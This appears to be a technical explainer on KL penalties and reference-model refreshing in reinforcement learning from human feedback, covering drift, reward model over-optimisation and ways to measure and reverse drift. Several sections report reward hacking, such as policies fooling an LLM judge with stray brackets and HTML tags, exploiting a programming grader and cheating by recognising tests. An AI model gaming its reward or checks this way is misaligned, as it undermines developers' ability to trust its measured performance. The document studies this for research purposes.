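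In this view, a larger β makes each step smaller, so training needs more rounds to reach the same endpoint. With a fixed reference, β determines where training ends.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use this as an argument for refreshing. With a fixed reference, the policy can come close to the highest reward only if the penalty is weak, which leaves it free to take a bad route. They constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE first pushed the probability of that answer almost to zero and took an enormous number of steps to recover, although the average reward rose throughout.

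A strong penalty with refreshes avoids the problem because each round is a small, easy improvement. If every round reaches its optimum, the average reward after *n* rounds falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\beta \ln C}{n}$$

where $C$ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability of giving a best answer. In the three-round example $C$ is 10, so the bound is 0.38, while the actual shortfall is only 0.02. Doubling the number of rounds halves the bound.

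Huang and colleagues do not distinguish between proxy and true reward, so their guarantee applies to whichever reward training maximises. If that reward is flawed, refreshing therefore leads the policy to the highest-scoring answers, including any that score highly by mistake.

### Random errors average out, but a consistent flaw does not

Refreshing does help with one kind of error. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) studied algorithms that estimate the value of each action and penalise KL divergence from the previous policy. They proved that the penalty implicitly averages the estimates from all the rounds so far. If the estimate in round $i$ is $q_i$, then

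$$\pi_n \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{n\,\bar q}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\bar q$ is their average. An estimate that is too high in one round can therefore offset one that is too low in another. In their bound on lost performance, the errors average instead of accumulating. The bound also grows in proportion to the horizon, which is roughly how many future steps matter, and not to its square. With a discount of 0.99 the horizon is about 100 steps, so the difference is between a factor of 100 and one of 10,000.

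According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Leverage the Average*, the KL penalty ensures convergence if the errors are independent and centred on zero. Neural networks may not meet that condition. *StaQ* (2025) points out that algorithms often reuse the previous round's network and some of its data, so successive errors are correlated. In a test on simple environments, the averaged error still fell below the latest error as training went on.

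A flaw in a fixed reward model does not average out, because it is the same in every round. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model always scores the longer one 0.1 too high. After 25 rounds, the average error is still 0.1. At β = 0.5, the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of 1.2 in the first round and about 150 over all 25. If the error were instead random and independent in each round, with a typical size of 0.1, the average would shrink to about 0.02 and the odds would typically change by a factor of less than three.

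Refreshing can therefore average out the noise from sampling a limited number of answers, but it cannot correct a reward model that consistently favours long answers, and repeated refreshes steadily strengthen that preference.

### When rounds stop early

The β/*n* result requires every round to reach its optimum. Huang and colleagues show that small errors are acceptable, but the acceptable error shrinks as rounds are added because errors compound. With $C = 10$, their theorem guarantees convergence only if each round's policy is within about 0.00008 nats of its optimum for three rounds, or 0.000005 nats for ten. A run that misses these targets may still converge.

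DeepSeek's R1-Zero run was far from meeting this assumption. At its β of 0.001, one completed round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the first 400 steps should have made the model correct on every training problem it could solve at all. Instead, its accuracy improved gradually throughout the run. The learning rate, clipping and the number of steps determined how far the model moved, so dividing 0.001 by the number of rounds does not give a useful estimate of that distance.

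A simple model shows what happens in between. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats training as a choice between good and bad answers and works with the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A KL penalty on that choice pulls the log-odds back towards the reference at a rate of β times the gap between them. Suppose that at each step the reward raises the log-odds of the flawed answer by 0.01 and the penalty closes 0.5% of the gap. With a fixed reference, the two effects balance when the log-odds have risen by 2, which matches β = 0.5. The table shows the result after 1,000 steps from a starting probability of 10%.

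| Reference | Rise in log-odds if every round were complete | Actual rise | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Refreshed every 200 steps | 10 | 6.3 | 98.4% |
| Refreshed every 20 steps | 100 | 9.5 | 99.94% |
| No penalty | – | 10.0 | 99.96% |

Very frequent refreshes bring the run close to training with no penalty, because each refresh resets the gap between the policy and the reference model before it can build up. Drift within a fixed number of steps is still limited.

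Ackermann and colleagues tested the formula with a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Each round lasted 200 steps, long enough for training to continue after the reward levelled off, so each should have come fairly close to its optimum. They compared a refreshed run at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The formula predicts equal proxy rewards after five rounds, at step 1,000. When they compared the runs at step 1,200, after six rounds, the proxy rewards were roughly similar but the true rewards were not, so the route to the optimum also affects the true reward.

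The formula also assumes the usual order of the KL divergence, but the K3 estimator in DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's loss has the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite order. With this penalty, the limit still loosens with each refresh, but by a different amount than the formula gives. In the three-round example, training with this penalty would raise the flawed answer's probability to 0.59, 0.85 and 0.95 after successive rounds, while one round with the penalty at a third of the strength would raise it only to 0.85.

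### Changing the reward or the prompts

If the reward changes between rounds, the final policy depends on the sum of all the rewards used. Correcting a flawed reward is then not enough to undo its effects. Suppose the flawed answer reaches 45% in the first round, the developers refresh the reference, and they then correct the reward so that both answers score the same. The flawed answer stays at 45%, because changing its share would not increase the reward. If they had kept the original reference, the penalty would have pulled it back to 10%. After a refresh, the flawed answer becomes less common only if the new reward scores it below the alternative.

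The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt's count of rounds includes only those in which it appears. If a prompt appears in two of ten rounds, the reward for its answers counts twice. Training on other prompts can still change the answers to this one through the shared weights, and each refresh makes those changes part of the new reference.

### Answers that training never samples

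Training can reward an answer directly only if the policy produces it. If the flawed answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have a 1% chance of including it. The formula would still raise its probability in every round, but a real run might never sample it.

Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, refreshing the reference model after each completed round makes finding a high-reward answer more likely than sampling only from the starting model. They present this as a benefit for finding correct answers, but the proof requires only that the answer score higher than the rest, so it also covers flawed answers. If the starting model gives the answer with a probability of 1% and β = 0.5, 30 samples from that model include the answer 26% of the time, while ten samples in each of three rounds include it 99% of the time. The 99% figure is optimistic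 because it assumes that the probability rises after the first round even if the answer has not been sampled yet.

### With a moving-average reference

A moving-average reference has no separate rounds to count, but it does not restore a fixed limit either. The analysis by Zhang and Ba implies that the penalty then slows the policy without stopping it. In the log-odds model above, a share μ of 0.005 leads to a steady rise of 0.005 per step, half as fast as with no penalty.

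A slower average slows the drift. When μ is small enough, every 1/μ steps add about as much drift as one completed round. At μ = 0.0005, 2,000 steps raise the log-odds by about 1.8, compared with 2 for a completed round. Partial refreshes also slow the drift. If each round reaches its optimum and the reference then moves 60% of the way towards the policy (the default in TRL), each refresh adds about 0.6 of a completed round's drift.

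These figures are calculated as if the log-odds were averaged. Software averages the weights instead, so the figures are reasonable approximations only while the policy and the reference stay close.

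## Does refreshing the reference lead to reward hacking?

Refreshing the reference removes some of the protection against reward hacking, but it does not always lead to it. In the most direct experiments with reinforcement learning, models trained with a refreshed reference mostly wrote better summaries than models trained with a fixed one. On general instructions, refreshing made little difference at two model sizes and gave worse results at a third. The effect of refreshing probably depends on how accurate the reward is for the answers the policy moves towards.

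### From drift to hacking

The argument that refreshing leads to hacking has three steps:

1. Each refresh loosens the limit on how far the policy can drift from the starting model.
2. A reward model usually learns from comparisons of the starting model's answers, so it makes more mistakes on answers that look very different.
3. If the policy learns to exploit one of those mistakes, the next refresh makes the exploit part of the reference, and the penalty stops discouraging it.

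The last step follows because each refresh resets the penalty to zero. In the earlier example, choosing a token that the reference model almost never used reduced the reward by 0.43. After a refresh, that choice would not reduce the reward, and the penalty would apply to any return to the original behaviour.

The argument shows only that reward hacking is possible. A model also drifts from its starting point when it learns to solve more problems, so to find out whether the drift is harmful, researchers have to measure the true reward as the policy changes.

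### How quality changes with distance

Asking people to judge every version of a model would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained language models with PPO to maximise the proxy reward and scored the answers with the gold model.

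The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The researchers call this over-optimisation. They found that the gold reward follows a simple curve:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, whose average gold reward is set to zero, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at a distance $e$ times as large. If the best policy has a KL divergence of 20 nats from the starting model, a policy at about 148 nats has the same average gold reward as the starting model.

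Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Training them on more comparisons also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to reward models scoring unfamiliar answers incorrectly. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher. The policy can then keep adding text long after the additions stop being useful.

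### A fixed penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty towards the starting model. The gold reward at any divergence was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending the run early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The researchers warn that these results could be sensitive to the training settings.

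If quality depends only on distance, refreshing just moves the policy further along the same curve. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 20 nats and each round of training adds 2 to $d$. A constant increase per round is a reasonable assumption because $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in runs without a penalty.

| Completed rounds | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) | Gold reward, as a share of the peak |
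|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 81% |
| 2 | 16 | 99% |
| 3 | 36 | 95% |
| 4 | 64 | 75% |
| 5 | 100 | 44% |
| 6 | 144 | 3% |

The first refresh helps because the policy had stopped short of the peak in true reward. Later refreshes are harmful, although the proxy reward would probably keep rising.

Developers can avoid this decline by also collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model before each round. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold reward after $k$ such rounds would be higher by $b\,d\ln k$, where $d$ is the total distance. In the example, every round would then add as much as the first. This assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the latest policy as the first was around the starting model, and the researchers expect the formula to fail with too many rounds.

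*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which do not train a separate reward model. In that study, the curve described how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data may not solve the problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. Training it on the starting model's answers produces the trade-off that works best for those answers, however many are used. Once the policy changes, a different trade-off would be better.

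To fix this, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to produce. If both answers in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. This needs no new labels, and in their experiments on summaries and chatbot answers it led to better policies than standard PPO training.

There is less agreement about the fixed penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as significantly reducing reward hacking but restricting what the policy can learn. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives an example of this restriction from programming tasks with a grader that the model could exploit. Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases when tested with the system prompt used in training. A stronger penalty suppressed the hacking, but the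 model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its level before training, so the effect looks a lot like that of early stopping.

Even so, KL divergence is only a rough guide to hacking. Gao and colleagues note that a small change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour, while a large change may not affect either reward. They also found that PPO's limit on distance from the old policy seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but could not explain why. How a policy reaches a given distance may therefore matter. The DPO experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues give this some support. Models trained with a fixed reference and a lower β did not score as high as those trained with a moving reference, although the models with a moving reference had also drifted further from the starting model.

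### When later rounds inherit a hack

The best evidence that hacked behaviour can persist between rounds comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter model for four rounds and retrained the reward model before each round on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model made these comparisons in place of human judges.

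The experiments compared starting each round from the original model, from the latest policy, and from a mixture of earlier weights. In the last two cases, the reference model also changed to match the new starting point.

Over-optimisation generally became less severe with each round as the reward models improved. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, but it limited how much the policy could gain from earlier rounds. Policies that kept some or all of their earlier training often did not recover if they were over-optimised in the first rounds, even though the reward model had since learned from their answers.

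This fits the concern about refreshing, but the experiments changed the policy's starting weights and the reference together. The KL penalty was also very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies probably failed to recover mainly because they started with the hacked behaviour, not because the penalty kept them there. A developer who notices hacking should therefore go back to an earlier version of the policy as well as the reference.

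### Refreshing with an unchanged reward model

The 2026 study on gradient regularisation by Ackermann and colleagues tested refreshing the reference model directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and never updated the reward model, so any improvement had to come from the policy's training. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training comparisons and judged the final summaries.

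The researchers used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. They tuned β separately for each method, trying values from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with refreshes. The table shows how often the gold model rated each model's summary above the one in the dataset.

| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
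|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, refreshed reference | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, refreshed reference | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, refreshing improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 percentage points and made almost no difference to the fourth. These gains are large and come from a measure of the true reward, so refreshing does not have to cause hacking. However, the table doesn't include an estimate of how much results vary between runs. With refreshes, the smaller Pythia model finished slightly ahead of the larger one, which suggests that small differences mean little.

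Ackermann and colleagues then checked whether the refreshes had simply weakened the penalty. They trained the smaller Pythia model with a fixed reference at several lower values of β, but none matched the refreshed run's gold reward. They also tried dividing β by the number of the current round while keeping the original reference. If every round reached its optimum, this would lead to the same policy as refreshing. This schedule did better than a constant β, but not as well as refreshing.

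These results contradict the idea that quality depends only on distance from the starting model. The researchers suggest that refreshing works better than lowering β because it keeps the policy close to a good region it found in the previous round. With a fixed reference and a weaker penalty, the policy could leave that region more easily.

Refreshing did not consistently help DPO here, unlike in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Their explanation was that refreshing stops DPO from making all of its stored answers less likely. Ackermann and colleagues point out that GRPO does not have this problem, because it trains on new answers from the current policy. The gains with GRPO therefore need a different explanation.

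### The case for flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues argue that refreshing the reference helps the policy settle at a flat optimum, where small changes to its weights barely reduce the proxy reward. At a sharp optimum, the proxy reward drops quickly in at least some directions. Hacking often depends on details that cause such drops when they change. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of some odd brackets, then mark it wrong once the brackets are removed. The quality of the answer hardly changes, so the large change in score must be a mistake.

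Their proof makes this precise for pairs of similar answers. Let δ be the largest distance at which two answers count as similar. The true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the true rewards of two similar answers differ by no more than $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than a larger amount $K$, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. The reward model's average loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

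$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $P$ is the share of such pairs among the policy's answers and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one answer.

Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.2, so people would prefer the better one no more than 55% of the time. If the proxy rewards differ by more than 2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer one answer more than 88% of the time. If one pair in ten is like this, the extra loss is at least 0.02. That minimum is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing, but the actual extra loss could be larger.

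The proof that flat optima make these pairs rarer needs stronger assumptions:

- The policy chooses from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise. A language model chooses separate tokens.
- The proxy reward's slope changes gradually from one action to the next.
- The true reward changes little between similar answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

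The argument also covers only hacking that depends on sharp changes in the proxy reward. A reward model that slightly raises the score for every extra sentence may have no sharp changes, and a policy can then settle at a flat optimum where its answers are far too long. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that favouring flat optima could even cause hacking with such a reward, although they did not see this in their experiments.

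The measurements fit the theory. After each refresh, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient became much larger. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The next round therefore began with a more accurate reward. This doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement, because all these quantities changed together as each round settled.

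If the explanation is right, developers should keep training after the reward levels off and only then refresh the reference. Refreshing every few steps would leave the policy no time to settle. In a comparison of refresh intervals, longer ones generally gave a better gold reward for the same drift. An interval of 400 steps took too much computation, so the researchers used 200 for most experiments.

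### Regularising the gradient directly

Ackermann and colleagues also developed a method that favours flat optima without refreshing the reference. Gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty for large gradients from the objective:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. (It is unrelated to the discount γ in earlier formulas.)

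Calculating this penalty's gradient exactly would require second-order information, which made TRPO computationally intensive. The method instead estimates it from two ordinary gradients. The software calculates the gradient at the current weights, changes the weights very slightly along that gradient, and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the slope less steep. The software then restores the original weights and makes one update that combines the usual gradient with this correction.

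The extra calculation for gradient regularisation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but total training time barely changed because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Gradient regularisation tests the theory better than refreshing does, because it acts on the gradient directly. With strong regularisation, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers than it had been at the start of training, which neither refreshing nor a fixed penalty achieved.

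The researchers compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward models and judged the final answers against reference answers.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
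| KL penalty with refreshes | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Refreshing the reference gave almost the same results as a fixed penalty for the two smaller models but did 3.6 points worse for the largest. The large gains on summaries therefore do not carry over to every task. Gradient regularisation did best at every model size.

Results also varied a lot between runs. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training a new reward model each time. Refreshing did 2.8 points worse than a fixed penalty in one run, 0.5 points worse in another and 3.9 points better in the third. That third run had the most accurate reward model and was the only one in which refreshing beat gradient regularisation. This is consistent with the freedom to drift being useful only when the reward is reliable, but three runs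 are too few to establish it.

The researchers stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, so these scores also can't show how badly a refreshed run would go wrong with longer training.

### How much depends on the reward

The mathematics experiments in the same study show how much the type of reward matters. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K and checked the final answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model judge, which saw the correct solution and gave a score from 1 to 5. Both reward schemes also gave credit for correct formatting. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

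| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model reached 72.9% accuracy when trained with the rule but fell to 1.9% with the judge, far below where it started. Models learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags. A fixed penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model, but with the rule it brought no benefit and made the smaller model worse. The researchers did not tune the penalty for this task, so a different β might have worked better.

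This experiment did not include refreshes. It would be a particularly useful place to test them, because the judge is easy to fool and the true accuracy is easy to measure. If the policy learned its trick with the brackets before the first refresh, the new reference would include it.

Learned rewards can also cause problems in larger models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that subtler signs of reward hacking, such as attempts to prolong the conversation, became more common in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training against a learned reward model.

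DeepSeek saw reward hacking while developing R1, a much larger model. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also made sure the preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall. Despite these precautions, a graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

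DeepSeek attributes the lower Codeforces score to reward hacking. But the score does not show that answers to general questions became worse, so training for helpfulness may instead have made the model forget some of its programming skills. Either way, the reward was no longer a good guide to the model's overall quality. DeepSeek kept preference rewards for the end of R1's training because of this problem.

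The report does not say whether the reference changed during the run in the graph, and it does not compare that run with one that used a fixed reference. The usual refresh every 400 steps may have contributed to the reward hacking. But if DeepSeek used the same β of 0.001 as in its main runs, even a fixed reference would have restrained the policy very little.

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had found them easy to hack in large-scale training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards as resistant to manipulation, but the exploitable programming grader showed that they can still be hacked.

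The effect of refreshing the reference depends on whether the reward comes from a rule or a learned model. Suppose that 9% of a model's programs are correct, 1% cheat by recognising the tests, and 90% fail. If a rule gives every passing program, including the cheats, a reward of 1, then in theory each completed round makes correct programs and cheats more likely by the same factor. Cheating rises from 1% to at most 10%, however often the developers refresh the reference. If a learned reward model instead scored the cheats 0.1 higher than the correct programs, 25 rounds at β = 0.5 would raise cheating to 94%.

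These proportions may not hold in real training, because an update for one prompt can change the model's answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that this effect can both suppress and amplify reward hacking. A rule-based reward makes refreshing safer, but if the model finds a cheat that works on many problems, it may still learn to use it everywhere.

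## How can drift be measured and limited when the reference moves?

Once developers refresh the reference model, they need a second, fixed point of comparison, normally the model training started from. Training software usually logs the KL divergence from the current reference, and every full refresh resets that value to zero. At the end of the three-round example, the logged divergence was only 0.09 nats, although the policy had moved 2.15 nats from its starting point.

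A moving-average reference makes the log even easier to misread, because no sudden drop shows that the reference has changed. In the earlier log-odds model, if the reference moves 0.5% of the way towards the policy at each step, a flawed answer that starts with a probability of 10% reaches 96% after 1,000 steps. The log would show a divergence of about 0.02 nats, while the divergence from the starting model would be 2.07 nats.

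### What to record instead

The most direct replacement is to measure how far the current policy has diverged from the starting model on a fixed set of prompts. The current policy answers each prompt, and the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens in the answer. The starting model can stay on disk between measurements, so this takes far fewer computing resources than a penalty that needs it at every step.

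Measuring the divergence in the opposite order takes even less compute. The starting model answers the prompts once, and developers save the answers with their probabilities. After that, only the current policy has to score them. But the two orders detect different changes. Suppose the starting model used some trick in one answer in a million, and the policy now uses it in one in ten. The divergence of the policy from the starting model is 1.06 nats. In the opposite order it is only 0.11 nats, because the saved answers almost never contain the trick and have become just 10% less likely. Saved answers therefore reveal lost behaviour better than new behaviour, so it is worth recording both values.

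Ackermann and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores against divergence from the starting model, even for runs that refreshed the reference. This let them compare refreshed and fixed references at the same amount of drift.

Divergence does not show whether a change is good or bad, so developers also need to test skills that training does not reward. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer technical questions. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose only from 4.43 to 4.62. But the share of programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark that it solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall is about five problems, which is a good reason to use several tests.

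The other essential measurement is the true reward on a sample of answers, as judged by people or by a strong model not used in training. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 200 comparisons and a win rate of 60%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a real fall of three points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The judge should also make different mistakes from the reward model. Noukhovitch and colleagues checked their results with two extra reward models that differed from the original only in their random seeds, so all three could share the same flaws.

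### Does divergence predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the main evidence that it does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised training across many settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised training.

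To find out why, they used a small image network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify both digits and clothing. They then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
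|---|---|
| KL divergence of the starting model from the trained one | 96% |
| KL divergence in the opposite order | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in internal activations | 52% to 55% |
| Change in weights, measured in three ways | 34% to 58% |

The earlier 96% figure therefore comes from this small network. For the language models, the figure was 71%, which is still a strong relationship. The best predictor is also the one that developers can calculate from saved answers.

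Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the policy's own answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning tends to raise the probabilities of both correct answers in proportion, to 80% and 20%, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting model. Supervised training on only the second answer would reach the same accuracy with a divergence of 2.30 nats. When the researchers gave the image network supervised labels that kept it as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

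Their language-model runs had no KL penalty, so they do not test whether one would reduce forgetting.

Later studies found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost performance on other tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that divergence tracked forgetting on one dataset but was often negatively correlated with it on another. That test used supervised training and had only six data points per model and task, so it is more a reason for caution about the link than a refutation of it.

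Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, raise a more basic objection. Developers usually measure divergence on prompts from the task they are training, but forgetting happens on other prompts. For an old task, they prove that performance can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts, using text written by the old policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, performance can fall by at most 16 percentage points. No such guarantee follows from a small divergence on the new task's prompts.

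The evidence on whether an ordinary penalty prevents forgetting is mixed. Luo and colleagues trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in sequence, and concluded that a penalty on current-task prompts does not reliably help. Yet their 4-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO, finished with an average accuracy across the tasks of 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports only a modest effect. The fixed prompt set should therefore include prompts for old skills as well as for the current task.

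### Moving the policy back

Elastic Reset, a method from Noukhovitch and colleagues, reverses some of the policy's drift. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At fixed intervals, it replaces the policy with that average, then resets the average to the starting model. The value network keeps what it has learned, which helps the policy recover.

*WARP* (Ramé et al., 2024) combines a moving-average reference with a step that moves the trained weights part of the way back towards the starting weights before training continues.

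| Method | What happens to the policy | What happens to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference refresh | Stays where it is | The reference becomes the current policy |
| Elastic Reset | Becomes its own moving average | The average returns to the starting model |
| WARP | Moves part of the way back to the starting model | The reference follows the policy as a moving average |

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested Elastic Reset on a task where they could measure drift exactly. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the English could deteriorate. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one, averaged over five runs.

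| Training method | German (rewarded) | English (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| English model not trained | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all the improvement in German without harming English. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, its reward was slightly higher than PPO's, and the HumanEval score stayed at 11.0%. In a separate test on film reviews, resetting the policy to the starting model, or to an average that was never itself reset, was less effective.

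The method needs one extra copy of the weights, which can stay in ordinary memory, and some training time to recover after each reset. In the translation task, the German score recovered within 5,000 of the 50,000 steps. The size of the change a reset will make to the policy is harder to predict. If the software updates the average at every step with a decay rate of 0.995, the average reflects weights from only about 200 steps earlier. Resetting to it would barely change a policy that has been exploiting its reward for thousands of steps. Even a larger reset doesn't change the reward, so the policy can learn the same exploit again.

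WARP's step back needs no further training, but it shrinks both useful and harmful changes. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance in weights, so moving halfway back removes about three-quarters of the divergence while keeping roughly half of the improvement. After a large change, the step is less effective. If the flawed answer in the three-round example depended on a single weight, moving halfway back would still leave it at 69%. WARP also merges several separately trained policies, which takes more computation and makes it harder to tell how much the step back contributes.

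Later work kept parts of these ideas. A 2026 study by Ackermann and colleagues, including Noukhovitch, kept a fixed schedule of resets but reset the reference instead of the policy. GLM-5's final distillation stage also pulls the policy back towards earlier versions, but through training.

Luo and colleagues instead protect the weights that changed most during each task by penalising further changes to them during later tasks. Their 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, although both had learned the individual tasks about equally well. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The extra computation is negligible, but the method doesn't distinguish skills from exploits, so if the policy learned to cheat on one task, the penalty could protect the weights responsible.

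### Retraining the reward model

Moving the policy back doesn't correct a flawed reward, but retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers can help, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. However, collecting new judgements in every round is expensive, which Ackermann and colleagues give as a reason to use a KL penalty instead.

Retraining the reward model also changes the scale of the proxy reward, so a higher score may come from the new reward model rather than from better answers. Developers can separate these effects by scoring a saved set of answers with both the old and new reward models.

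Updating the reward model with new comparisons cannot correct the judges' own mistakes. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will learn that preference. The update also does little for skills that the comparisons don't cover. Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that updating the reward model during training can make drift worse, so developers should still measure the distance from the starting model.

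### Stopping at a divergence budget

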